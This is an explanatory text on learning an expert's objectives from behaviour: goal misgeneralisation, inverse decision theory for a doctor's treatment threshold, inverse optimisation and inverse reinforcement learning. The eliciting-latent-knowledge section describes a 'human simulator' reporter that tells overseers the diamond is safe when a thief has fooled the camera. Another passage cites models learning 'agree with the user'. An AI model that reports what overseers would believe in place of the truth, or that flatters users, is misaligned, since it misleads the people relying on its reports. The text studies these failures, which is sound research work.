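Scoring a model on the objective itself, rather than on labels, doesn't necessarily remove the ambiguity. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind showed this with an agent in a simulated 3D world that had to visit coloured spheres in the correct order. The order changed from one run to the next, and the agent didn't know it at the start. The agent received a reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a penalty for visiting a wrong one. During training, a partner bot often went round the spheres in the correct order, sometimes disappearing partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the route after the partner had gone.

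The researchers then replaced the partner with one that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed it, was penalised repeatedly, and did far worse than an agent moving at random. Its inputs included the rewards and penalties it had just received, so it could have detected the problem. But the partner had always been right during training, so following it had earned the same reward as visiting the spheres in the correct order.

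Shah and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, when a model keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them for something other than the intended goal. The agent still got around obstacles skilfully while following the wrong partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck, which they count as a loss of skill.

The paper defines a model as having a goal if its behaviour amounts to doing some task well, whether or not it represents the task internally. The experiment is therefore evidence about how the agent behaves, not about what it pursues in any stronger sense. Training also included a separate exercise in predicting where the partner was, which may have pushed the agent towards the partner. Nobody designed this agent to fail, but the paper says that many of its other examples were built to show the effect, so they can't be used to estimate how common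 it is.

One of those other examples is closer to cloning. The researchers gave Gopher, a large language model, ten worked dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. They then asked it for 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, and it replied "What's 6?". The ten dialogues fitted both the rule "ask for whatever you don't know" and the rule "ask at least one question first".

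Methods that infer a reward from people's judgements can have the same problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes work on three robot tasks in which a model learned a reward from people's choices between pairs of runs. The learned reward could depend on the wrong features even with many comparisons. So an explicit reward can be as wrong as a cloned policy, though it may be easier to inspect.

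### The human simulator

In the spheres experiment, the researchers knew the correct order, so they could see the agent fail. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, deals with cases where the people supplying the labels can't tell the right answer. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Part of the system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. To predict this well, it has to model what will happen in the room, including whether a thief will put a fake picture in front of the camera.

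The developers would like to ask the system whether the diamond is still there. They add a second part, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions. They train the reporter on people's answers, using only simple situations in which people can be confident of what happened. At least two kinds of reporter would get a perfect score:

- A *direct translator* takes what the predictor has worked out about the room and puts it into human terms.
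- A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would conclude, and reports that.

When a thief fools the camera, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator answers that it is safe. The developers want the right answer, but they have only the expert's labels, and the human simulator is a perfect clone of the expert. If some of the labels are wrong, the human simulator has a lower training loss than the direct translator because it reproduces the mistakes.

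Christiano and colleagues consider several remedies and try to defeat each one. A developer could penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But if the predictor is very large and works in unfamiliar terms, the dictionary could be more complicated than the model of a person. Penalising computing time runs into a similar problem, although they regard it as more promising. The developer could also get labels from people who know more, such as people who planned the theft themselves or have AI assistants. But a reporter that simulates a very well-informed person would match those labels too, and would still be wrong about a theft that even such a person couldn't detect.

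The report rejects a remedy if any consistent scenario defeats it, however unlikely. It therefore shows that these remedies aren't guaranteed to work, but leaves open how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Some evidence suggests that training can produce the intended reading. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (2024) repeats an experiment by Mallen and Belrose, who trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" was in the prompt. They then trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on prompts without Bob. On prompts with Bob, the probes could often recover the right answer even though the model's output was wrong. This problem is easier than the vault because the researchers already knew all the right answers.

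### Imitative generalisation

The human simulator and the direct translator give the same answers to the training questions, so more questions of that kind can't distinguish them. *Imitative Generalisation (AKA 'Learning the Prior')* (Barnes, 2021) explains Paul Christiano's proposal to choose between rules by using people's sense of what is plausible.

The example is a set of labelled photographs of dogs in which every husky happens to be standing on snow. A developer wants to label new photographs, and some of the huskies in these are on grass. "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf" fits the labelled photographs perfectly, and so does "a husky is a picture with a lot of white in the bottom half". A network might well learn the rule about white pixels, but a person would find it absurd. The people available don't know the breeds, so they can't simply label the new photographs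 themselves. The proposal has five steps:

1. Show people many possible sets of written instructions, each called *z*, and ask how plausible each one is. Train a model to predict their answers.
2. Show people labelled photographs together with some *z*, and ask how likely each label would be if *z* were true. Train a model to predict these answers too.
3. Search for the *z* that scores best on both counts, and keep retraining the two models as the search reaches new kinds of instructions.
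4. Give the winning instructions to people, who use them to label a sample of the new photographs.
5. Train a final model on those labels, and use it for the rest of the new photographs.

The score in step 3 is the logarithm of the instructions' plausibility plus the log-probability of all the labels:

score(*z*) = ln *P*(*z*) + Σ ln *P*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*, *z*)

By Bayes' rule, the *z* with the highest score is the one a person should think most probable after seeing all the labels. If people find the description of a wolf-like dog 10,000 times as plausible as the rule about white pixels, that adds ln 10,000, or about 9.2, to the description's score relative to the rule's. The white-pixel rule would need a log-likelihood more than 9.2 higher to score higher overall, but in the example it fits the labels no better.

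The three models all imitate people, so the method still relies on cloning, but each model only has to deal with inputs like those in its own training data. People, with the instructions in front of them, handle the change from snow to grass. This would help with the doctor's chest-pain patients, because someone given the instruction "treat when the risk is at least 10%" could take the virus into account. It would help less with the hospital that has only clear cases. People could choose between *c* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.5 only by their own view of how bad a missed attack is, so the result would partly reflect their objective instead of the doctor's.

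Barnes calls the idea more of a research proposal than an algorithm, and the main difficulty is deciding what *z* should be. Written instructions that contained everything a vision model has learned would be extremely long, and some knowledge, such as how proteins fold, may be impossible to put into words. Searching through long texts is also slow, because training can't adjust words by tiny amounts as it adjusts the numbers in a network. Similar searches do work for shorter instructions, and developers already use them to find good prompts for language models. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) reports that favouring natural-sounding prompts can help them work on new inputs. But requiring natural wording is a much weaker constraint than requiring content that people find plausible.

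Alternatively, *z* could be a neural network with notes explaining what its parts do. People could then use the network's dog-ear detector without describing ears in words. But the notes could be false. The network would fit the labelled photographs just as well with its snow detector misnamed a "husky detector", so somebody would have to notice that this part ignores ears, tails and fur.

People also have to judge how plausible the whole of *z* is, which is hard if it contains thousands of statements. *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out that a long list of independent statements is probably false somewhere, even if each statement is almost certain. For example, 1,000 independent statements that are each 99% likely have only about a 0.004% chance of all being true. Real statements overlap in meaning, so the correct figure depends on how they are related. A person can check only a few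 at a time, and checking every pair isn't enough to work out the chance that all of them are true. For example, when a four-sided die is rolled, any two of the statements "it is 1 or 2", "it is 1 or 3" and "it is 1 or 4" are both true a quarter of the time, and all three are true together a quarter of the time. If the last statement is changed to "it is 2 or 3", any two are still both true a quarter of the time, but all three are never true together.

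Christiano and colleagues warn that the *z* that predicts best may not use familiar concepts such as "diamond", in which case people couldn't use it to answer a question about the diamond. Even with a good *z*, the final model could match people's answers for some other reason and later stop matching them. In a podcast quoted in *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Barnes said of the proposal that there was not yet "anything in mind here that actually seems like it would work".

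### Objections to the premises

Developers score a clone only on its labels, but inductive bias also affects which rule it learns, and may favour the intended one. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simple rules first. For a language model that already has a concept of honesty, "be honest" might be a simpler fit to the training examples than "say what the labellers would believe". The paper adds that this bias won't always help, because a bad rule can also be simple. One such rule is "agree with the user", which people's feedback often rewards.

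Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find particular objects in mazes, such as a red cross, and then tested which goals they had learned by giving them choices between pairs of other objects. The choices were surprisingly consistent, and a single score for each object predicted the more popular choice in about 90% of pairs not used to fit the scores. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour, and goals from an earlier stage of training persisted after a later one. Inductive bias in these simple mazes was therefore fairly predictable, but it didn't depend on the developer's intent, so a developer who wanted an agent that looked for red things would often have got one that looked for crosses.

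Preferring the simpler rule doesn't help at the hospital with only clear cases, because "treat above 10%" and "treat above 50%" are equally simple. A model that had read medical guidelines might still choose well, but it would have learned the trade-off from the guidelines and not from the doctor's labels.

The number of rules that fit the labels also depends on the data. If the doctor sends home patients with an 8% risk and treats those with a 12% risk, *c* must be between 0.08 and 0.12, provided that the doctor follows the threshold rule and the analyst knows the risks. Files from the time of the virus would also let the analyst distinguish "treat this symptom" from "treat when the risk is at least 10%", if they recorded that the virus was circulating. Shah and colleagues found that variety helped in a simple game where agents collected apples and needed shields against monsters. Agents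 trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were nearly always present, kept collecting shields after all the monsters had gone, but agents trained on 100-step games didn't.

Knowing what to vary is difficult. Some facts are the same throughout any dataset, and a developer may not realise that they matter until they change. For example, a scheduling assistant trained before 2020 could have learned "book a restaurant" instead of "arrange to meet wherever the user prefers".

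A few informative cases may not be enough either. If one patient in a thousand has a risk of 30% and all the others are clear cases, a clone that acts as if *c* were 0.5 instead of 0.1 still agrees with the doctor 99.9% of the time. The wrong decision raises the expected loss by 0.2 for that one patient, or 0.0002 on average. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a related result for agents trained on a reward. Such an agent can pursue the wrong goal and still be close to the best possible average if the situations that distinguish the two goals are rare enough. Training to minimise the worst shortfall across situations avoids this in theory, but in the paper's experiments it reduced the problem and didn't always eliminate it.

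Some demonstrations can prepare a clone for circumstances that are missing from its data. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) trained clones on an expert that had to control a system of five connected variables, with different connections in every run. The expert first changed each variable in turn to see its effects, then used what it had learned to make one of the variables as large as possible. Variable D never affected variable E in the training runs but strongly affected it in the test runs, where the clones discovered this and used it to get close to the best possible results. They had learned how to find out which rule applied, because the demonstrations covered many different systems and showed the expert experimenting, and because the clones could experiment for themselves. A clone that sees one symptom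 and can only say "treat" or "don't treat" cannot experiment in this way.

Lampinen and colleagues also used training data in which several rules always gave the same answer. Adding written explanations of the right answers allowed their agents to learn the intended rule. This result doesn't contradict the argument about labels, because an explanation gives the model more information than the label does.

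The remaining premise, that the rules disagree about cases that matter, is sometimes false. If no patient with a risk between 5% and 60% ever comes to the hospital, it makes no difference whether the clone acts as if *c* were 0.1 or 0.5. And if a clone made the right decision in every possible case, there might be nothing more of the expert's objective to capture. This is nearly true for the doctor, because the right decisions at every level of risk determine *c*.

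*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that makes good decisions under a very wide range of changes to its environment, when it knows what has changed. The paper proves that, for almost all decision problems of a certain kind, the agent's decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate model of what causes what. The proof covers problems like the doctor's, where the decision doesn't affect the fact the doctor is trying to predict. A clone that coped with every new test and every new virus would therefore have learned a lot about heart attacks. The theorem takes the objective as given, so it concerns the agent's knowledge of the world and not how the agent weighs errors.

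A developer can't check every possible case, though. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) gives an example of two internal models of the world that both fit everything an observer has seen an AI system do, but lead to opposite decisions after the environment changes. The observer may still be able to rule out some decisions. Someone who has seen only the hospital's clear cases, and trusts the doctor to follow the threshold rule, can predict what the doctor will do for a patient with a 3% or a 70% risk, but not for one with a 30% risk.

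## Inferring how an expert weighs errors from yes-or-no decisions

If a doctor follows the threshold rule (treat when *q* ≥ *c*) and the analyst knows each patient's risk, every treated patient puts an upper limit on the doctor's *c* and every untreated patient puts a lower limit on it. *Inverse decision theory* uses these limits to find which losses would make the doctor's decisions best, given the probabilities. Ordinary decision theory starts with the probabilities and losses and finds the best decision.

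### Working backwards from medical practice

The method was developed for cervical cancer screening. In the standard procedure, a woman had a Pap smear, then a closer examination called a colposcopy if the smear was positive, then a biopsy if the colposcopy was positive, and was treated only if the biopsy was positive too. The losses are hard to write down because they mix money with health. Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2004), in *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio*, assumed that the standard procedure was the best one and calculated which losses would make it so, using published figures and a sample of 624 women. They found that treating women straight after a positive colposcopy would be better if the net loss from treating a healthy woman was less than 1.4 times the extra loss from a biopsy. Anyone who thinks the biopsy should come first must therefore think that needless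 treatment is at least 1.4 times as bad as a biopsy.

They also found that the ratio of cost to benefit was at least 0.0862. If "cost" means the harm of treating a healthy woman and "benefit" means the gain from treating a woman with the disease, this ratio is *c*/(1 − *c*), so *c* is at least about 0.08.

Swartz, Cox and colleagues (2006), in *Inverse decision theory*, found evidence supporting the standard procedure. A year later, in *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis* (Davies, Cox and colleagues, 2007), the same five researchers concluded that the procedure was probably not optimal, and that it would be better to do a biopsy on every woman with a positive smear. They explain that if a procedure is optimal, the method gives information about the losses. Otherwise, it shows which losses would have justified the procedure, and doctors can judge whether those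 are reasonable. The calculation is the same in both cases, so its output is evidence about what the experts want only if there is some other reason to think they are choosing well.

### From four costs to one number

Laidlaw and Russell added a statistical analysis, which covers a single decision with two options. The general formula for reducing four costs to the single number *c* is

*c* = (*C*_FP − *C*_TN) / [(*C*_FP − *C*_TN) + (*C*_FN − *C*_TP)]

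where FP is a false positive (needless treatment), FN a false negative (a missed attack), and TN and TP are the correct decisions for patients without and with an attack. The emergency doctor's costs were 1, 11, 0 and 2 in that order, so *c* = 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1.

The table below checks the reduction for a hospital where 5% of patients are having a heart attack:

| Policy | Average cost, using all four costs | Average loss, using only *c* = 0.1 |
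|---|---|---|
| Treat nobody | 0.55 | 0.045 |
| Treat everybody | 1.05 | 0.095 |
| Treat 12% of patients, including four-fifths of those having attacks | 0.27 | 0.017 |

In each row, the first figure is ten times the second, plus 0.1, so both columns rank the policies the same way. The 0.1 is the harm that heart attacks do even when the doctor treats all of them (5% of patients, with a harm of 2 each).

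The reduction also limits what anyone can learn from decisions. A doctor with costs of 100, 1,400, 0 and 500 has the same *c* and would treat exactly the same patients, so no number of observed decisions could distinguish the two doctors, though the difference between them would not affect any patient. Decisions can also fail to reveal whether a doctor cares about what would have happened otherwise, for example by counting it as worse to treat a patient who would have recovered anyway. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) shows that when there are only two options, any such loss that is additive (roughly, a sum of separate terms for the outcome of each option) leads to the same best decisions as some ordinary loss.

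Calculating *c* requires the losses from both kinds of error. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) includes an exercise on this. If a model is given only the loss from a miss, 80, the correct answer is that information is missing. If it is also given the loss from a false alarm, 20, then *c* is 0.2, and the model should act when the probability is 30% because that is above *c*.

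### Finding the point where decisions switch

To estimate *c*, the analyst sorts the patients by risk and looks for where the decisions change. Suppose the patients had risks of 2%, 4%, 6%, 8%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 30%, and the doctor treated only the last four. Then *c* is above 0.08 and at most 0.12.

More patients narrow the range, but only if their risks fall inside it. To get within *ε* of the true *c*, it is enough to see one patient whose risk is less than *ε* above *c* and one whose risk is less than *ε* below it. Let *p_c* be the density of patients near the threshold, so that each of these two bands contains a share of at least *p_c ε* of all patients. The chance that *m* patients all miss a given band is then at most (1 − *p_c ε*)^*m*, which is less than e^(−*m p_c ε*). If this is no more than *δ*/2 for each band, the estimate is within *ε* of *c* with a probability of at least 1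 − *δ*. Solving for *m* gives Laidlaw and Russell's result:

***m* ≥ ln(2/*δ*) / (*p_c ε*)**

For 95% confidence, *δ* is 0.05 and the numerator is about 3.7. The number of decisions the analyst needs is then:

| Share of patients within 2 percentage points above *c* (and the same below) | *p_c* | To find *c* within 0.02 | To find *c* within 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1 | 185 | 369 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 369 | 738 |
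| 0.1% | 0.05 | 3,689 | 7,378 |

Halving the error takes twice as many decisions, compared with four times as much data for an ordinary average. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that, in general, no other method can improve on this formula by more than a constant factor.

Predicting the doctor's decisions requires no condition on *p_c*, because if few patients are near the threshold, few predictions depend on where it is. Suppose the predictions from an estimated threshold match the doctor's decisions for 99% of patients. If *p_c* is 0.5 all the way between the estimate and the true threshold, the estimate is off by at most 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. If *p_c* is 0.05 over that range, the estimate can be off by 0.01/0.05 = 0.2.

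### Easy decisions reveal nothing

Decisions made under uncertainty can reveal how a person weighs different errors. Laidlaw and Russell point out that nobody would quarantine a traveller who has tested negative for a dangerous disease on a test that is never wrong, however they weigh public health against personal freedom. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, people with different priorities will disagree, and we can infer those priorities from their decisions. Similarly, we can learn something about how jurors weigh convicting the innocent against freeing the guilty from their verdict on circumstantial evidence, but not from their verdict on someone whose confession is irrefutable.

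A hospital with a perfect test for heart attacks would be an extreme version of the hospital with only clear cases. Every risk would be 0 or 1, so a doctor with *c* = 0.01 would make the same decisions as a doctor with *c* = 0.99. Laidlaw and Russell prove that without uncertainty, any method of estimating *c* has at least a 50% chance of a sizeable error for some doctors, however many decisions it uses.

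This was surprising because researchers who inferred objectives from behaviour had mostly assumed that the person they observed could see everything relevant. Some who tried to relax that assumption found that uncertainty made an already difficult problem harder. Uncertain cases do make cloning harder in some ways. With the perfect test, a perfect clone would be trivial to make, but it would contain no information about how the doctor weighs errors.

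The drawback is that the most informative decisions are probably also the hardest to make. Laidlaw and Russell discuss earlier methods that ask people about their preferences and choose questions that are easy to answer. They see a trade-off, since an expert is more reliable on easy cases, but only cases close to the threshold show exactly where it is.

### Doctors who use only part of the record

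So far, the doctor has made the best use of everything in the patient's file. Laidlaw and Russell also consider a doctor who is too busy for that and chooses the best rule from a restricted set, such as the rules that depend only on heart rate. Here is an example with *c* = 0.1:

| Heart rate | Risk according to the full record | Average risk in the group | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raised | 4% for half of them, 20% for the other half | 12% | Treat all |
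| Normal | 2% for nine in ten, 40% for one in ten | 5.8% | Treat none |

An analyst who used the full record would see the doctor treat patients with a 4% risk and send home patients with a 40% risk, which no threshold can explain. If the analyst knows that the doctor looks only at heart rate, they can replace each patient's risk with the average risk for that heart rate. A threshold can then explain the decisions, and *c* must be between 0.058 and 0.12. A wider range of heart rates could narrow this interval. The formula for the number of decisions is the same as before, except that *p_c* now refers to the average risks. The only extra condition is that raising *c* must never turn a "don't treat" into a "treat", which is true of rules based on any fixed part of the record.

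Inferring *c* is harder if the analyst suspects that the doctor ignores part of the record but doesn't know which part, because the analyst then also has to work out what the doctor uses. In the general result, the number of decisions needed grows with 1/*ε*² instead of 1/*ε*, and in some cases this can't be avoided. A long record alone doesn't add many decisions, because the number needed grows in proportion to how many items the doctor uses, but only with the logarithm of how many the record contains.

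This result also needs a condition that can fail. In Laidlaw and Russell's example, translated to the hospital, two test readings are always both positive or both negative. The average risk is 40% for patients near zero on the first reading and 60% for patients near zero on the second. A doctor who looks only at the first reading and has *c* = 0.4 will treat exactly the positive patients. So will a doctor who looks only at the second and has *c* = 0.6. Even an unlimited number of decisions couldn't show which doctor made them. This ambiguity between doctors who use different parts of the record can't arise if any two parts either give every patient the same risk or lead to decisions that differ by some minimum amount.

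Recovering *c* exactly requires a fairly specific account of the doctor's mistakes. It is not enough to assume that the doctor's average loss is close to the best possible. However small the allowed gap, there are cases in which the same decisions would be close to optimal for two different values of *c*. If few patients are near the threshold, misplacing it raises the average loss very little, so a nearly optimal doctor could have put it almost anywhere.

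### What inference costs and what it buys

Unlike cloning, inferring *c* requires *q* for each patient, and Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that their assumption of a known distribution of right answers rarely holds in practice. A hospital would have to estimate the risks from past diagnoses. To estimate risks just below the threshold, it needs the diagnoses of patients it sent home, but it may have lost track of some of them. If the estimated risks near the threshold are 2 percentage points too high, the estimate of *c* will also be about 0.02 too high, and collecting more decisions won't correct it.

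In return, the hospital gets a number that it can combine with new facts, such as the lower risks after the change of blood test. It can also use *c* to improve on the doctor's decisions. A clone of the doctor who looks only at heart rate would keep treating patients with a 4% risk and sending home patients with a 40% risk. With *c* = 0.1 and the full record, the hospital would send the first group home, reducing the expected loss per patient from 0.096 to 0.036, and treat the second group, reducing it from 0.36 to 0.06.

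However, *c* stays the same only as long as the consequences of each decision do. Suppose a new drug makes needless treatment a quarter as harmful. The ratio of the two penalties changes from 1:9 to 0.25:9, so *c* falls to about 0.027, and the hospital can work this out from the old *c*. Now suppose treatment becomes more effective, so that a treated attack does 1 unit of harm rather than 2. Missing an attack is now 10 units worse than treating it, rather than 9, and *c* falls to 1/11, or about 0.091. The hospital can't calculate this from the old *c*, because it doesn't include how bad a treated attack is.

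### Whose probability is it?

The method assumes that the analyst's *q* is also the doctor's. If a doctor with *c* = 0.1 overestimates every risk by half, the doctor will start treating at a true risk of 6.7%, and the analyst will conclude that *c* is 0.067. The decisions look exactly like those of a more cautious doctor with accurate beliefs. Mullainathan and Obermeyer's evidence that doctors rank patients wrongly suggests that this could plausibly happen. The same problem would arise if a doctor judged risks correctly but gave too much weight to small probabilities when deciding, as some psychological theories predict.

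The same reasoning can also be used to infer beliefs. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) gives models a known threshold, varies it, and infers their beliefs from the point where their decisions switch. For the stronger models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, the inferred beliefs were fairly close to the probabilities the models reported when asked. An analyst can infer either the belief or the weighing of errors from a single switching point, but must already know the other.

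Language models are convenient subjects because they can be asked for their probabilities separately from their decisions. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested four model set-ups on four medical tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and diabetes. For each patient, they asked for the probability of disease and, separately, for a decision of ill, not ill or defer. They then looked for the penalties that best explained the decisions, assuming that a model was most likely to choose the option with the lowest expected penalty but might not always do so.

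The inferred costs accounted for 61% to 82% of the decisions, depending on the model. The models' own statements of how they weighed errors accounted for only 24% to 60%, so asking the decision maker is no substitute for inference. The estimates were not very sensitive to noise in the probabilities. Shifting the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratio by at most 2.5%.

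When Yamin and colleagues put a probability in the prompt, the models' decisions became more consistent, but the costs they implied also changed, with the models acting as if deferring had become more costly. This matters because the main advantage of knowing *c* is being able to combine it with better probabilities. The researchers used the old costs and the true probabilities to predict how much each model would improve when given those probabilities. The predictions had a weak negative correlation with the actual improvement (−0.26). When the costs were estimated again from the new decisions, the correlation was 0.75. So a model could be fairly consistent under one prompt without having an objective that carried over to another.

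More capable models may apply a threshold more consistently when its description changes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, told models what threshold to use and checked whether they could recover it from the models' decisions. They described the same threshold in three ways. For a threshold of 20%, they could state it directly, say that a miss was four times as bad as a false alarm, or offer a bet that gained 4 points if the event happened and lost 1 if it didn't. The recovered thresholds for GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they compared, were close to the instructed ones for all three descriptions. The thresholds for the two weaker models varied with the description and were often higher for bets, which Smolin and Wilder note could be a reasonable aversion to risk.

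### More than one *c*, and things the analyst can't see

A doctor may also weigh errors differently for different patients, such as those with and without insurance, an example Laidlaw and Russell give. An analyst who suspects this can split the data and estimate *c* for each group. Suppose the doctor's threshold is 10% for insured patients and 20% for the rest. Then a patient with a 15% risk gets treated only if insured. Comparing thresholds is a better test of fairness than comparing treatment rates, because the rates would differ anyway if one group was sicker. But it requires enough patients in each group near that group's threshold.

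The analyst can't keep splitting the data into ever smaller groups. If every patient could have a different *c*, any set of decisions would fit, because *c* could be below *q* for everyone the doctor treated and above it for everyone else. The estimate is informative only because the analyst assumes that many patients share the same *c*.

Finally, the doctor may notice something that isn't in the files. Suppose a group of patients has a recorded risk of 8%, but the quarter of them who are pale have a risk of 20% and the others 4%. A doctor with *c* = 0.1 treats only the pale ones. The analyst can't see who was pale, and finds that the doctor treated a quarter of a group of apparently identical patients who were all below the threshold. The doctor seems inconsistent or overcautious but is following the rule.

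The analyst can test whether the doctor knew more than the records show. If the doctor didn't, then among patients with the same recorded risk, the treated patients should be no more likely to have had an attack than the untreated ones. Here, 20% of the treated patients had one, compared with 4% of the untreated, so the doctor must have known something else. Smolin and Wilder applied a similar check to language models and found that capable models' decisions usually contained little information about the right answer beyond the inferred belief. A model's only information about a case is in its prompt, which the analyst can read. The analyst can't control what information human doctors have, and the check needs a reliable diagnosis for the patients they sent home.

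### Predicting the next decision or identifying the objective

Many decisions aren't yes-or-no, such as how large a dose to give. *Inverse optimisation* deals with these more general problems. An analyst sees someone solve many versions of an optimisation problem and looks for an objective that explains the solutions. Mohajerin Esfahani, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues (2015), in *Data-driven Inverse Optimization with Imperfect Information*, define separate losses for different things the analyst might want:

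- The *identifiability loss* is the squared difference between the value that the true objective gives to the observed decision and the value that the candidate objective gives to it.
- The *predictability loss* is the squared distance between the observed decision and the nearest one that would be optimal under the candidate. If the candidate implies a dose of 50 mg and the doctor gave 60 mg, it is 100.
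- The *suboptimality loss* is how much worse the observed decision is than the best available one, according to the candidate.

The identifiability loss measures what matters to someone who wants to learn the objective, but calculating it requires knowing the true objective, so it is useful only for testing methods in simulations. Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues add that the objective can't be learned from decisions alone, because many objectives have the same best decisions, such as one objective and another with every cost doubled. At best, the analyst can learn which decisions are optimal in each situation. The doctor's *c* can be recovered because the assumptions leave only one unknown number, and the decisions determine it once there are enough borderline cases.

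The predictability loss is the natural choice for forecasting decisions, but minimising it can be computationally intractable for large problems, and the suboptimality loss is often much easier to minimise. The true objective makes both losses zero if the expert is perfectly consistent, but minimising the two losses can give different answers when the data contain mistakes.

For yes-or-no decisions, the predictability loss is the number of disagreements. The suboptimality loss of a wrong decision is the distance between the patient's risk and the candidate *c*, since the expected losses of treating and not treating differ by that much. Take the eight patients from before and add a ninth, with a risk of 60%, whom the doctor sent home by mistake. No threshold now fits every decision. Counting disagreements still puts *c* between 0.08 and 0.12, where the ninth decision is the only disagreement.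 The total suboptimality loss is lowest when *c* is between 0.12 and 0.15, because raising the threshold slightly reduces the loss from the ninth decision.

Chan, Sandholtz and Yousefi (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference*, give this dependence on the choice of loss as a reason not to rely on a single best estimate. Their method produces a range of plausible objectives. It explicitly assumes that errors arise either because something disturbs the expert's best decision or because the expert's objective varies a little between decisions. In simulations, the ranges contained the true objective about as often as they should and narrowed as the number of decisions grew.

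## Telling an expert's goals from an expert's mistakes

An estimate of a doctor's *c* always depends on an assumption about the doctor's mistakes, even if the assumption is that there aren't any. Even a complete record of an expert's behaviour would not make such an assumption unnecessary.

### The easy goal inference problem

In a post for the Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, Paul Christiano imagines an analyst with unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The analyst only has to describe roughly what the person wants, in any reasonable form. Christiano calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because real analysts have much less data and computing power, but he considers it far from solved.

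The table is a perfect clone of the doctor, containing the decision for every possible patient, including those who arrive after the change of blood test or during the virus. A developer who wants a system exactly as good as the doctor needs nothing more, but building a better one requires knowing which entries are mistakes. Suppose the doctor sends home patients who have a 20% risk but no chest pain. A better system would treat these patients if the doctor's decision is an oversight, but would send them home too if the doctor knows that the treatment is unusually dangerous for them.

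Making predictions more accurate, the usual way to improve a model, leads only to mimicry here, because the most accurate model of the doctor makes all of the doctor's mistakes. Any improvement on the doctor has to come from the assumed error model, which determines what to keep and what to discard. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair". Accuracy also can't be used to tell which error model is right, because one that attributes a decision to "oversight" and one that attributes it to "good reason" predict the same decisions.

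Most error models in use are simple, such as random noise added to otherwise sensible choices. Christiano objects that people are not rational agents with some noise on top. A principled answer to what the human brain is optimising would most likely be something like reproductive success, which isn't what anyone means by a person's goals. He makes an exception for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, where people are nearly rational and a simple error model is about right. He doubts that such a model would work for designing a city or running a company.

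### Many rewards for the same choices

Even an expert who never makes mistakes can leave the objective unclear. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the field that infers a reward from behaviour, usually over many steps. Ng and Russell introduced the problem formally in 2000, and their paper already described this ambiguity, as Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Take a driver who can go to work by the motorway or the back road and always chooses the motorway. All of these rewards explain the choice:

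| | Motorway | Back road |
|---|---|---|
| Strong preference | 100 | 0 |
| Slight preference | 1 | 0.9 |
| Indifference | 0 | 0 |

The last row is possible because a driver who doesn't care may as well take the motorway every day. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that Ng and Russell proposed choosing a reward under which the expert's behaviour beats the alternatives by a margin. This selects one reward without showing that the others are wrong. The same paper describes a later method by Abbeel and Ng, which matches the expert's average totals of chosen features, such as minutes spent in traffic. Matching these totals is enough to imitate the expert, but it doesn't determine the reward.

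Some of this ambiguity, such as the overall scale of the rewards, is harmless. More observations can reduce the rest. If the driver still uses the motorway after a £3 toll is introduced, the motorway must be worth at least £3 more to the driver than the back road. Christiano's table would include the driver's choice at every possible toll, so it would show the exact difference if the driver always chooses the better option.

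### Rational, anti-rational or indifferent

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that proviso. They describe a person by a reward *R* and a *planner* *p*, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (*p*, *R*) explains the observed policy *π* if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

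Suppose the doctor sees three groups of patients. The doctor treats those with a 20% risk and chest pain, and sends home those with a 20% risk and no chest pain, as well as those with a 2% risk. Most people would say that this doctor has a *c* of about 0.1 and overlooks heart attacks without chest pain. But several other pairs give exactly the same decisions:

| Reward | Planner | What a system that maximised this reward would do |
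|---|---|---|
| The usual one, with *c* = 0.1 | Picks the best action, but overlooks attacks without chest pain | Treat both 20% groups |
| 1 for whatever the doctor does, 0 for anything else | Picks the best action | Copy the doctor |
| −1 for whatever the doctor does, 0 for anything else | Picks the worst action | Do the opposite of the doctor |
| 0 for everything | Follows fixed habits and ignores the reward | Anything |
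| The first reward with its sign reversed | The first planner, but picking the worst action | Treat only the 2% group |

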